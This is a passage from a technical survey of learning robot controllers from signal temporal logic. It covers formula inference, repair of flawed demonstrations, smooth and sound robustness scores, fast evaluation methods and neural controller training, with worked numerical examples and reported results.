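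The teacher, however, was a program that never made a mistake, and the learner knew the size of the target to within one. When the learner used wrong hints to exclude formulas, it found the target in only 58 to 74 of 100 attempts on unrestricted runs. The formulas also contain only true-or-false statements. An STL formula has numerical thresholds as well, so no program can list all the candidates.

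Roy and Huang's taxi example shows a subtler limit. In their simulation, the taxi cannot complete a delivery without a pickup, so "eventually reach the goal" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then reach the goal" agree on every feasible run, and no question can distinguish them. But if someone reused the shorter formula for a taxi that can drive to the goal empty, the formula would accept a trip that delivers no one.

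### Inferring constraints from what experts forgo

A program can also generate its own negative examples if it is given the expert's objective. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) do this in *ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning), assuming a known reward for the task, such as getting close to a goal. If a policy trained on that reward takes a route that the experts consistently avoid, the experts were presumably obeying some rule against it.

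The method alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for a formula. It represents formulas as trees, swaps and alters their branches, and fits the numerical thresholds. A formula scores the share of the earlier policies' trajectories that violate it, with a penalty for size. If even one demonstration violates it, the share counts as zero.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying the formula. Trajectories from this policy join the earlier ones, and the search for a formula starts again.

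The formulas are in truncated linear temporal logic, which, like STL, has thresholds on real values but has no time intervals on its operators. To judge a learned formula separately from the policy, Cho and colleagues took 1,000 trajectories that satisfied it and counted how many violated the true formula. The table gives the results for one learned formula per task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Violate the true formula |
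|---|---|---|
| Always avoid red regions, and avoid blue ones until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% |
| Press a roller on the ground between two points and nowhere else | 100 | 0% |
| Insert a peg in a shallow hole while keeping contact | 100 | 11.2% |

For the first task, the learned thresholds were within 7% of the true ones. For the second, the program returned "((eventually blue) until green) until red". This formula mostly enforces the right order, though it looks odd. As long as the robot has not reached red, it must still go to green and then to blue. There is at least one gap, because under the usual reading of "until", a robot that starts inside the red region has already satisfied the formula and need not go anywhere else.

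Cho and colleagues used the learned formulas to train policies in new environments. Their method had the lowest violation rates, and the rival methods exceeded 85.9% in all cases but one, but its rate on the peg task was still 63.3%. Most of these violations were slight, and a single bad time step counted as one. Cho and colleagues also blame the reinforcement learning, which treats the constraint as a penalty that a high reward can outweigh. The 11.2% in the table supports this explanation, since it suggests the formula was much better than the policy trained on it. They also tested the peg formula on a real robot arm. The demonstrations used holes tilted by at most 10 degrees, and the arm inserted the peg at −25, 60 and 90 degrees after four hours of further training for each angle.

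### When the recording is wrong

Under ILCL's scoring rule, any single demonstration can rule out a formula, so one faulty recording can eliminate the true one. Some earlier methods, which *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) reviews, allow for wrong labels, such as a bad run labelled as good. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with errors in the trajectory itself, such as those caused by a failed sensor.

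One method treats a recording as a table of true-or-false values and assumes that at most k of them are wrong. Each recording then stands for a group of possible true runs. With two statements and two time steps there are four values, so k = 1 gives a group of five, made up of the recording and the four runs that differ from it in one value. The program looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one run in each group, but may fail on a certain share of the groups. It needs both good and bad examples. The groups grow quickly with k, and for three statements over five steps they contain 16 possible runs at k = 1 and 1,941 at k = 4.

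In one test, the true rule was "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". Fahim and colleagues corrupted the recordings in four ways and allowed the formula to misfit a quarter of the groups. In three of the four cases, the program returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the implication and omits the temperature. This is not an absurd description of the data, but it would be a very bad specification for a controller, because a system that never switches on the air conditioning satisfies it.

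The results on six further formulas were similar. "Never x" became "not x at the first step", and "eventually x" became "x at the first step". The method usually kept more of the temporal structure than the earlier program it was compared with, but it took up to 73 seconds to run, and in ten attempts it never returned a formula equivalent to the true one. Fahim and colleagues call the results preliminary and judged closeness by inspection, leaving a formal measure to future work. One likely cause of the errors is that the method both favours short formulas and tolerates misfits, so it can choose a short wrong formula over a longer correct one.

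### Repairing flawed demonstrations

Flawed demonstrations are much easier to handle when the formula is known. Leung and Pavone assume that all their demonstrations satisfy it, and a computer can check this by scoring each one. One could discard the failures, but with only eight drives, each one discarded removes an eighth of the demonstrations, and a drive that clips an obstacle once may be good everywhere else.

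*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) corrects such trajectories before learning from them. A temporal behavior tree has STL formulas at its leaves and combines them with nodes for "first this, then that", "at least M of these" and "any one of these". When a demonstration violates the tree, the method looks for a trajectory of the same length that satisfies the tree and obeys an approximate model of the robot's motion. Among such trajectories, it looks for the one with the smallest total distance from the original, summed over all steps.

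Solving this exactly requires a mixed-integer program, which is computationally hard. Where the motion model allows it, Puranic and colleagues first fix which parts of the specification to satisfy and when. If the robot must reach two of three goals, for example, they pick the goals and times that the flawed trajectory comes nearest to satisfying, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If that has no solution, they try other choices until time runs out. Repairs took under a second on a small grid and under three seconds for a car-like robot. Repair is far easier than planning from scratch because the demonstrator has already made most of the choices, even if not quite correctly.

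A repaired trajectory contains positions but no controls, so a network cannot imitate it step by step. Puranic and colleagues use the positions to guide reinforcement learning. They define a potential F(p) that is high when the robot's position p is near a repaired trajectory and lower when it strays too far, and add γF(p_{t+1}) − F(p_t) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum over a run, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. The bonus can therefore speed up learning, and in the standard theory it does not change which policy is best. It also does not depend on how the robot steers, so repairs made with one vehicle model can guide a different vehicle.

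The 50 demonstrations per task came from partly trained or careless software agents. On the grid, the method led to faster learning than a sparse reward. In a simulation with one robot, 20 hazards and a new layout in every episode, the method and a reward designed by experts both succeeded in all 100 test episodes, with similar rates of obstacle violations. With two robots sharing two goals, both again succeeded in every episode, but the method's violation rate was 47% lower than the expert reward's.

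None of these comparisons includes a policy guided by the unrepaired demonstrations, so the contribution of the repair is unknown. The reward also included a score from the behavior tree, which could account for part of the improvement. The potential pools positions from many layouts, so it can attract the robot to a spot that was free in one layout but holds an obstacle in another. Puranic and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose making the potential depend on what the robot currently observes.

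## Using the robustness score as a training signal

A robustness score can train a controller because a computer can calculate how the score would change if the controller's parameters changed slightly. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) showed how to do this for any STL formula with standard neural-network software. Its program, STLCG, turns the formula into a computation graph, which calculates the score from the trajectory using simple operations such as subtraction, "min" and "max". The software then uses backpropagation, which starts at the score and works backwards, multiplying the derivatives of the operations along each path and adding up the results. This gives the derivative of the score with respect to every state.

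### From the score to the controller

The graph can extend beyond the trajectory. The controller computes each control from the states so far, and the model of the robot's motion computes the next state. If θ stands for the controller's parameters, then

dρ/dθ = Σ_t (∂ρ/∂z_t) · (dz_t/dθ), where dz_{t+1}/dθ = (∂f/∂z_t) · (dz_t/dθ) + (∂f/∂u_t) · (du_t/dθ).

The factor ∂ρ/∂z_t comes from the formula, and dz_t/dθ comes from the model and the controller. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes this kind of training. Training simulates a controller that reads the history, using a known model and many initial states, then averages the robustness scores and backpropagates through all the time steps to the network's weights.

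Training on the robustness score requires a differentiable model. In one task in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023), a robot's battery jumps back to full when the robot reaches a charging station, and the derivative does not exist at the jump. Meng and Fan replace such jumps with steep but smooth transitions.

### One time step gets the whole gradient

In the earlier example, with positions 0, 1, 2, 4, 3.5 and the formula "eventually x is at least 3, and always x is at most 4.5", the score of 0.5 comes from the "always" part at the fourth position. The score's derivative is −1 with respect to that position and 0 with respect to the other four.

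Suppose each control is added to the position, so the controls were 1, 1, 2 and −0.5. The fourth position is the starting point plus the first three controls, so the derivative of the score is −1 for each of those three and 0 for the last. "Min" and "max" select a single moment, but the gradient passes back through the model to every control that led up to it.

Lowering the fourth position raises the score until the position reaches 3.75, where both parts of the formula score 0.75. Just below 3.75, the first part has the lower score, and the derivative switches from −1 to +1. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would jump back and forth across this point. On a longer trajectory with twenty violating samples, each step corrects only the worst one. When the obstacle clause has the lower score, the gradient also contains no information about the goal until the robot clears the obstacle.

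### Smooth replacements and their errors

The usual remedy is to replace "max" with the log-sum-exp function,

(1/β) · log(e^{βa₁} + … + e^{βaₙ}),

and "min" with its mirror image, obtained by changing the sign of the inputs and of the result. The number β sets the sharpness. Venkataraman and colleagues give the error bounds: the smooth maximum lies above the true maximum by at most log(n)/β, and the smooth minimum lies below the true minimum by at most the same amount. The error is largest when all n values are equal.

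This error can change the verdict. Suppose "eventually φ" covers five time steps and φ scores −0.2 at each. The formula is violated, but its smoothed score at β = 1 is −0.2 + log 5, or about +1.41, which suggests it is satisfied by a wide margin. A satisfied formula can also appear violated. For the five positions above, "always x is at most 4.5" holds with a margin of 0.5, but its smoothed score at β = 1 is −0.09.

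A larger β reduces the error but concentrates the gradient again. The table compares several replacements for "max" on the specification "eventually x is at least 3", whose exact score is 1.

| Replacement for "max" | Score for the five positions | Derivative for each position | Score for five values of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact) | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | −0.2 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 1 | 1.59 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.55, 0.34 | +1.41 |
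| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0.99, 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, β = 1 | 0.56 | −0.03, −0.04, −0.04, 0.80, 0.32 | −0.2 |
| Sparsemax, γ = 1 | 0.66 | 0, 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25 | −0.2 |

In a nested formula, the operators' errors add up. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) gives rules for bounding the total error for four smooth measures and points out that each operator can have its own sharpness.

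The "until" operator routinely produces equal scores, the worst case for log-sum-exp. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot arm that must stay out of a zone until it has picked up a part. If the arm clips the zone before the earliest permitted pick-up time, that violation limits the score of every later pick-up time. Many candidates then tie at the same small negative value, to which log-sum-exp can add as much as log(n)/β. In a test with a simulated wheeled robot, a planner that required a non-negative log-sum-exp score returned a trajectory that violated the formula.

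### Scores that keep the correct sign

A smoothed score is sound if it is positive only when the trajectory satisfies the formula. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, get a sound score by keeping log-sum-exp for "min", where it underestimates, and using the softmax-weighted mean for "max". The mean weights each value aᵢ in proportion to e^{βaᵢ}, so it can never exceed the largest value. However, three of the derivatives in the table are negative, so raising one of the first three positions towards the target would slightly lower the score.

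Averages offer another way to keep the sign. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first scale all scores to lie between −1 and 1. For "always φ" over N samples with scores ηᵢ, there are two cases:

- If every ηᵢ is positive, the result is the geometric mean of the numbers 1 + ηᵢ, minus 1.
- Otherwise, the result is the sum of the negative scores divided by N, with positive scores counting as zero.

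"Eventually" uses the same rules with the signs reversed. Five scores of −0.2 correctly give −0.2. The result also depends on how often and how strongly the trajectory satisfies the formula. Liu and colleagues used this score to generate the training data for their recurrent network, but the score is not smooth where a subformula changes between satisfied and violated. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) removes this defect by using other kinds of mean.

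These averages preserve the sign of the robustness score but not the margin. If one of 100 samples scores −0.5 and the rest are positive, the arithmetic-geometric score for "always" is −0.005, and its derivative with respect to the violating sample is 0.01. Both shrink in magnitude over a longer horizon. Spreading the gradient across time steps helps with "eventually", because any of several steps might become the successful one, but it can weaken the training signal for "always", where only the few violating samples need correcting.

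Damera and colleagues address this with sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remainders add up to a constant γ. The derivatives are these remainders divided by γ. After a small correction, the smoothed score never exceeds the exact one and falls short of it by at most γ/2 per operator, regardless of the number of samples.

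Extending the horizon of their simulated arm task from 10 to 80 seconds reduced the share of the gradient on the violating samples from 0.22 to 0.04 with a sound version of log-sum-exp, but the share stayed at 1 with sparsemax. On the wheeled-robot problem where the log-sum-exp planner had gone wrong, sparsemax gave a trajectory that satisfied the specification with the required margin. These planning results do not show how much sparsemax would help in training a network.

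The best evidence on smoothing in network training comes from Meng and Fan, who varied the sharpness β of log-sum-exp in a driving task. The trained controller satisfied the formula in 54% of test cases at β = 1, 95% at β = 10, and about 96% from β = 100 to 10,000. The rate was low at β = 1 because a single operator's error could exceed 2 over their tasks' horizons of 10 to 25 steps, while they trained for a margin of 0.5. More surprisingly, the almost exact "min" and "max" at large β did no harm. One likely reason is that they trained on 50,000 initial states. The critical moment differs between trajectories, so the average gradient covers many time steps even if each trajectory contributes only one.

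Leung and colleagues suggest starting with a low sharpness and raising it during training. This spreads the gradient early and makes the smoothed score accurate by the end. The exact score takes little computation and should be used to check whether a finished trajectory satisfies the formula, whichever smoothing was used in training.

### Three ways to compute the score

Training evaluates the score and its gradient many thousands of times, so both must be fast to compute. Nested formulas make this harder because the outer operator needs the inner formula's score from every starting time, a list called the robustness trace.

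STLCG computes the trace by reading the signal once in reverse, as a recurrent network would. For "eventually x is at least 3", suppose the predicate scores are −3, −2, −1, 1, 0.5. The program starts with 0.5 and keeps a running maximum: 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1. In forward order the trace is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5. If the operator has a time limit, the program stores the recent values in a sliding window instead. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast because it does many calculations at once, speeds this up little. For "until", the computation time also grows with the square of the signal's length T.

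Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, remove the waiting with a method borrowed from transformers, the networks behind today's language models:

1. Copy the signal into a table with one column for each starting time.
2. Mask the entries that lie outside the time window for that column.
3. Take the maximum of every column at once.

For "eventually[0,1] x is at least 3", the first four columns keep the pairs (−3, −2), (−2, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 0.5), and the last keeps 0.5 and a padding value. The column maxima are −2, −1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The mask can also have soft edges, which lets gradient descent adjust the deadlines. STLCG could not do this because the interval determined the size of its hidden state.

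Masking needs more memory because its table has about T² entries for a signal of T steps, and about T³ for "until", which needs a third dimension for the possible switching times. On a GPU, with signals of up to 512 steps, masking typically cut computing time by about 95% in the JAX library and 85% in PyTorch. On a CPU with JAX, however, "until" took about nine times as long as with STLCG.

*ScanSTL* (Alcan, 2026) avoids both the waiting and the large table. The maximum of a long list does not depend on how its values are grouped, so the program can combine neighbouring values in parallel, then combine neighbouring results, and so on. The number of rounds grows only with log T. For a time window of fixed width, the program divides the signal into blocks of that width. Each window then covers the end of one block and the start of the next, so the program only has to combine two stored results.

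"Until" is harder because the first condition has to hold up to the switch. Alcan summarizes each stretch of signal with two numbers: A, the lowest score of the first condition, and C, the best "until" score with a switch inside the stretch. Joining an earlier stretch to a later one gives

A = min(A₁, A₂), C = max(C₁, min(A₁, C₂)).

In other words, either the switch happens in the earlier stretch, or the first condition holds throughout that stretch and the switch happens in the later one. For "x is at most 2.5 until x is at least 3" on the same five positions, the first three positions give A = 0.5 and C = −1, and the last two give A = −1.5 and C = −1.5. Joining the two stretches gives C = max(−1, min(0.5, −1.5)) = −1, which matches the score found earlier under the inclusive rule.

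| Program | Order of computation | Memory for "eventually" and "always" | Cost of "until" |
|---|---|---|---|
| STLCG | T steps, one after another | at most T values in the hidden state | time grows as T² |
| STLCG++ | all windows at once | grows as T² | memory grows as T³ |
| ScanSTL | about log T rounds | grows as T | work and memory grow as T |

Alcan timed ScanSTL, STLCG++ and STLCG on nine formulas using a CPU. At 512 samples, ScanSTL computed the scores on average 243 times as fast as STLCG++ and 140 times as fast as STLCG, and the gradients 104 and 57.5 times as fast. At 32 samples, it was only about three to six times as fast, and Leung and Pavone's 55-step task is near that end of the range. On a GPU, STLCG++'s masking was faster than ScanSTL for simple "eventually" and "always" formulas at 128 and 512 samples.

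The difference is clearest in a planning test with a simulated robot dog, which had to escort a person to safety and then visit two places. Repairing a 500-step plan that violated the specification took 7 milliseconds with ScanSTL and 11 seconds with STLCG. For a 300-step plan, STLCG++ had not finished preparing its program after two minutes, and a single table for "until" would have had 32 million entries.

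These speeds for "until" apply to the exact score. Log-sum-exp gives the same result however its inputs are grouped, so smooth "eventually" and "always" stay fast. But the rule for joining two "until" stretches fails once smooth functions replace "min" and "max", and ScanSTL's smooth "until" again takes time and memory that grow as T². The result of a softmax-weighted mean also depends on how its inputs are grouped, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that using it step by step in STLCG distorts both the score and the gradient.

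### What faster evaluation does not fix

The optimization problem remains non-convex, as Gilpin and colleagues note for log-sum-exp robustness. Training can therefore get stuck in a local optimum, as gradient-based planning can, and Meng and Fan list this as a limitation of their method. Faster evaluation lets a program try more starting points in the same time, but no number of attempts guarantees success.

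Long rollouts can also make gradients vanish or explode, because the derivative of a late state with respect to an early control is a product with one factor for each step in between. If a disturbance to the state shrinks by 10% per step, then over 55 steps the effect of the first control on the last state is multiplied by 0.9⁵⁴, or about 0.003, which leaves too little gradient to guide changes to that control. If the disturbance grows by 10% per step, the effect is multiplied by 1.1⁵⁴, or about 172, and a small parameter change can throw the trajectory far off. The controller's reactions to the state contribute to each factor, so the problem can appear or disappear during training.

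Smoothing does not prevent this, because it changes only the derivative of the score with respect to the states. A planner can avoid the long product by treating every state as a separate unknown and requiring consecutive states to agree with the model. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) uses this technique, called multiple shooting, so each predicate's gradient goes directly to the state it concerns. A controller trained on its own rollouts cannot do this, because its states come from running the model step by step. For the same reason, the simulation stays sequential however fast the scoring becomes.

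## Training from a formula and a few demonstrations

Leung and Pavone train a recurrent network using a known model of the car's motion, a differentiable robustness score and a small set of human drives. All the training takes place before the car sets off. The loss has one term for the formula and another for the human drives, and they argue that training on the formula alone gives a worse controller.

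### From a picture of the scene to a drive

The controller receives the scene as a stack of top-down images made of zeros and ones. One image marks the coverage region, where the car must spend four seconds moving slowly, another marks the obstacle, and another marks the goal. Because the images are separate, the network does not have to learn to tell the regions apart. If someone moves the obstacle, the program draws new images, and the same trained network can drive in the new layout. Every layout must include a goal because the formula refers to one.

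A simulated drive has four steps:

1. A convolutional network, a kind of network designed for images, condenses the images into a short vector. Two small networks turn this vector into the two parts of the LSTM's first hidden state.
2. The LSTM takes in the car's present state, updates its hidden state and produces an output vector.
3. Another small network turns this output into a raw number u′ for each control, and a fixed function maps u′ into the permitted range.
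4. The motion model computes the next state from the present state, the controls and a random disturbance. The program then returns to step 2, until it reaches the last time step.

For a control with limits u_min and u_max, the function in step 3 is

u = ½(u_max − u_min) · tanh(u′) + ½(u_max + u_min).

The car can steer by at most 0.344 radians, or about 20 degrees, to either side, so here u = 0.344 · tanh(u′). A raw output of u′ = 1 gives 0.262 radians, and u′ = 3 gives 0.342, so the steering angle always stays within the car's limits. The gradient is weak near those limits, though. At u′ = 3 the derivative is only 1% of its value at u′ = 0, so a network that has learned to steer as hard as possible is slow to learn to steer differently.

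The network receives the images only at the start. Its hidden state must then preserve both the layout and a record of what the car has done, and the network gets no new images if something in the scene moves.

### What the loss rewards

For N simulated drives with robustness scores ρ₁, …, ρ_N, the loss is

L = (1/N) · Σ LeakyReLU(−ρᵢ) + γ · L_imit, where LeakyReLU(x) = max(0.01x, x).

The first term depends on how well each drive satisfies the formula. A drive with robustness −0.5 adds 0.5 to the sum, while a drive with robustness +0.5 subtracts only 0.005. Training therefore mainly improves the drives that fail, because improving those that already succeed lowers the sum very little. In this task, robustness cannot exceed +0.5, because the car must be slower than 0.5 m/s at the goal and its speed cannot be negative.

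Even so, the controller with fewer failures does not always have the lower loss. Suppose one controller scores +0.5 on 99 drives and −0.3 on the hundredth, and another scores +0.1 on all hundred. The first has a mean loss of −0.00195 and the second −0.001, so minimising the loss favours the controller that fails once.

Meng and Fan use the loss max(0, m − ρ), which penalizes a drive only when ρ is below a margin m. With m = 0, this is Leung and Pavone's loss without the small reward for success. In Meng and Fan's driving task, the controller satisfied the formula in 78.8% of validation cases at m = 0, 91.2% at m = 0.1 and 95.7% at m = 0.5. A controller that only just satisfies the formula on its training cases evidently fails on many new ones. Leung and Pavone did not test a margin, although their loss does keep pushing ρ up once a drive succeeds, a hundredth as strongly as it does for failures.

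The second term, L_imit, measures how far the controller's trajectories are from the human drives. For each drive, the program runs the controller from the same starting state in the same scene and compares the two trajectories. The error is the mean squared difference in the states plus a weighted mean squared difference in the controls. Ordinary imitation trains the network to match the person's control at each state the person visited. Here the controller's own controls determine which states it reaches, so a small early error that grows into a large detour raises the loss, and training can correct it. The weight γ sets how much L_imit counts.

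### The adversarial loop

A controller trained on random starting conditions can still fail on conditions that the sample missed. Leung and Pavone look for such failures and train on them:

1. Draw N random pairs of an initial state and a scene, and train the network on them.
2. Hold the network fixed and simulate further random pairs. Discard those that satisfy the formula and keep those that violate it, until there are enough violations or a stopping rule applies.
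3. Draw N new random pairs and add the violating ones.
4. Train on the combined set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for K rounds.

The loop shifts the training set toward failures. If 5% of random pairs fail and the search adds as many failures as there are random pairs, failures make up 52.5% of the new set.

The search is only weakly adversarial, since it draws pairs at random and keeps the ones that fail. It needs about 20 simulations to find a failure when 5% of pairs fail, and about 1,000 when 0.1% do, so it slows down as the controller improves. Leung and Pavone mention more directed methods, such as following the gradient of the robustness with respect to the initial state. They chose random sampling because any violation is useful for training, not just the worst one. The disturbance is also random, so a pair that fails in one simulation may succeed in the next.

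They also state that the loop is not guaranteed to converge or to eliminate all violations. One reason is that the algorithm replaces the training set each round and drops the violations found earlier, so the network can lose in round four what it learned in round two.

### What the car learned

The test car follows a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. Its state is its position, heading and speed. It can travel at up to 5 m/s and accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s². Leung and Pavone give the variance of the steering noise as 0.05. This implies a standard deviation of 0.22 radians, about two thirds of the largest steering angle, which is a severe disturbance for any controller.

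The scenes vary much less than the image input would allow. The coverage region moves along a line, with its position drawn between 1 and 10 m, and the obstacle always lies halfway between that region and the goal, so this single number determines the whole scene. The 32 human drives would be about 0.3 m apart if they were spread evenly along the line.

The controller trained with γ = 0 always passed to the right of the obstacle, so it missed coverage regions on the left. Leung and Pavone compared robustness over 512 test samples for several values of γ, with no corrections during the drive. Mean and median robustness were both highest at γ = 1.4. At that weight, more adversarial rounds raised both further, and they kept the controller trained with five rounds.

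Gradient descent can get stuck on one side of an obstacle. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 1 m, and the car passes 1.2 m to the right of its centre and misses the coverage region by 0.4 m. The robustness is then −0.4. Moving the path to the left-hand side in small steps would take it through the obstacle's centre, where the robustness is −1. Gradient descent makes small changes in the direction that increases robustness, so the car stays on the right.

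Now suppose a person passed 1.2 m to the left of the centre. The two paths are 2.4 m apart beside the obstacle, so the squared distance is 5.76. If the car's path moves to the centre, the squared distance falls to 1.44. The imitation error drops by 4.32 while the formula's loss rises by only 0.6, so the combined loss can decrease all the way across. The real imitation error is an average over all time steps and state variables, which makes the drop smaller, so the weight γ matters.

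The adversarial loop cannot do the same. It adds more scenes with the coverage region on the left, but the path still has to cross the obstacle in each one.

For the road construction task, Leung and Pavone trained a second controller with eight human drives. The car had to stay on the road, avoid the obstacles, keep below 0.55 m/s within 1.2 m of an obstacle, and then drive faster than 1 m/s for two time steps in the goal region. They show one successful trajectory, in which the controller was corrected during the drive, and give no success rate. The evidence that demonstrations help training therefore comes only from the first task.

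### Training on robustness alone

Earlier work trained controllers without demonstrations. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2020), in *Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers*, maximise the lowest robustness over a set of initial states, whereas Leung and Pavone minimise an average loss. Yaghoubi's doctoral thesis (2021), *Optimization Based Verification and Synthesis for Safe Autonomy*, gives the full account. The program updates the network by gradient steps, then uses simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective, to look for initial states that violate the formula. It keeps every violating state in the training set permanently and reports failure if the network cannot learn to handle a new one.

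Their first test is close to Leung and Pavone's. A vehicle had to visit one goal and then another while avoiding an unsafe region, in 40 steps of 0.05 seconds. The network had two hidden layers of five neurons each and received only the present state. Robustness was the only training signal, and the method worked:

| Range of initial headings | Gradient updates needed | Violating states found afterwards |
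|---|---|---|
| 22.5 degrees | 8 | none |
| 45 degrees | 576 | two, both corrected by retraining |

An ordered task with an obstacle therefore does not always require demonstrations. But the vehicle always started from the same point, and the goals and the unsafe region never moved. Yaghoubi also drew 20 sets of random initial weights and started training from the best set, because gradient steps only improve the network locally. Even in this small problem, doubling the range of headings took 72 times as many updates.

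In the second, harder test, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to fly around a tall wall and reach a goal region between steps 32 and 35. Yaghoubi first trained the network to stay close to a rough motion plan that satisfied the formula, although the quadrotor could not follow the plan exactly. The plan served much like a demonstration because it indicated which way to go, but it contained positions and no controls. Gradient steps on robustness then corrected the one sample trajectory that still failed.

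An evolutionary search that maximised robustness directly, without the plan, also produced a controller, but it took about 24 hours, compared with less than nine for the method with the plan. On a fine grid of initial positions, both controllers failed in a few places, though the failures were smaller for the one trained with the plan. The two methods also use different optimisation algorithms, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the plan.

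Yaghoubi's thesis supports Leung and Pavone. Yaghoubi concludes that using robustness as a final reward improves performance, but that training a robust controller on it alone seems difficult. For tasks that involve reaching a goal and avoiding obstacles, Yaghoubi instead trains the controller to imitate a solver's solutions to an optimisation program.

Training is difficult partly because gradients can vanish or explode over the many steps of a long simulation. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, reduce this problem without demonstrations. In each training round, their program uses the network at only some of the time steps. At the others, it uses fixed controls that an earlier version of the network produced, so the gradient passes through far fewer copies of the network. The selected steps can include the critical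 time, the step that determines the robustness. They report that training takes minutes instead of hours and works for tasks with thousands of steps. They assume that the motion has no random disturbance, and they note that training does not guarantee success from every initial state.

Their network receives the present state and the time, and has no memory. In the conference talk *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Feedback Controllers for Temporal Logic Tasks*, Fainekos (2024) judged that training memoryless networks for tasks of medium length had become feasible. Fainekos still listed recurrent networks under complex formulas, the kind of controller that Leung and Pavone train, as an open research problem.

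### Neural predictive control

Meng and Fan also train without demonstrations, but their network predicts controls from the current state for only the next 10 to 25 steps. The car or robot carries out the first control, and the network then predicts a new sequence from the new state. Training took two to 12 hours on one graphics processor.

The network has no memory, so Meng and Fan add the information it needs to the state by hand. Take the requirement "always[5,10] stay at A". One time unit later it should read "always[4,9] stay at A", but a network whose only input is the position cannot account for the elapsed time. Meng and Fan therefore add a timer τ that counts up from zero and rewrite the requirement as "whenever τ is between 5 and 10, stay at A". In their navigation task, the state includes the battery level and the time the robot still has to spend at the charging station. The state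 also includes the positions and sizes of obstacles, so one network can handle many layouts.

Methods that train without demonstrations can still use guidance besides the formula. Their loss can include a separate performance term, often the average distance to the goal, which steers the robot in a useful direction even when the robustness gradient does not.

They tested six tasks: driving through intersections, a maze, two ship-steering tasks, navigation with a battery, and a robot arm. They measured the share of short segments, one starting at each time step, that satisfied the formula. Excluding one competing method, the network beat the best of the others by 45 percentage points on navigation, 20 on the harder ship task and 8 on the arm, and came within 3 points of the best on the other three tasks.

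That one rival was the cross-entropy method, which samples many sets of network parameters, keeps those with the best robustness scores and samples again around them. It uses only these scores, without gradients or demonstrations. It did slightly better than Meng and Fan's network on navigation and both ship tasks, and much worse on the other three. Meng and Fan suggest that it did well because the tasks are short and have few controls.

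These results show that a network can learn conditional tasks, such as "if the battery is low, go and charge", without human examples. They do not transfer directly to Leung and Pavone's car, because a 55-step task that the controller must complete as a whole leaves more room for early mistakes than a segment of at most 25 steps.

Other designs build the formula into the network. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) describes a controller, with or without memory, whose final layer enforces constraints derived from the formula. Training then needs no reference controls prepared in advance.

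### Choosing the times first

An "eventually" requirement doesn't specify exactly when the robot must reach a goal, which makes partial progress hard to reward. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) chooses the times before the robot moves. For "eventually[0,160] A and eventually[0,160] B", it might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. The task is then a sequence of timed goals, and reinforcement learning can reward the robot for getting closer to the next one.

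The policy receives the chosen times, the present time step, the number of subgoals completed, a flag for subgoals that require the robot to stay somewhere, and a record of whether it has broken any "always avoid" constraint. The reward has a term for the distance to the current subgoal, bonuses for each subgoal and for the whole task, and a penalty for broken constraints. It also includes the robustness score at the end of the run.

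Many schedules are impossible, such as one that requires reaching two distant regions one time step apart. The program therefore searches for good schedules using the critic, a network that reinforcement learning trains to predict future reward. It starts from a random schedule, moves one time by one step, and compares the critic's predictions V for the two schedules. It accepts the change with probability min(1, exp(V_new − V_old)). A change that lowers the prediction by 1 still has a 37% chance of being accepted, which helps the search avoid getting stuck on a poor schedule. Training mixes these schedules with random ones and with the best found so far.

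With a simulated four-legged robot, the critic's predictions showed two separate groups of good schedules, one visiting A first and one visiting B first. The same policy could carry out both. Ordinary gradient training might settle early on one order and never explore the other. Here the order is an input, so the program can still change it after training.

Meng and colleagues tested ten formulas in each of five simulated environments, training each controller seven times with different random seeds. The average success rate was 87.5% for a point moving in a plane, 86.5% for a quadrotor and 61.6% for the four-legged robot. Most competing methods had success rates below 10% on the quadrotor and the four-legged robot.

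One competing method followed the gradient of the smoothed robustness through the motion model. Meng and colleagues describe it as similar to Leung and Pavone's method and to neural predictive control. It did well on a robot arm and kept its success rate on long tasks in the plane. Its success rate dropped sharply on the quadrotor, and it failed completely on the four-legged robot, where the simulator's gradients are only approximate. Because this version had no LSTM, demonstrations or adversarial loop, its failures are evidence against training on robustness gradients alone, but little evidence about the full 2022 method.

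The ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, is the most useful result for the question of demonstrations. It used all ten formulas for the point in the plane:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.7% |
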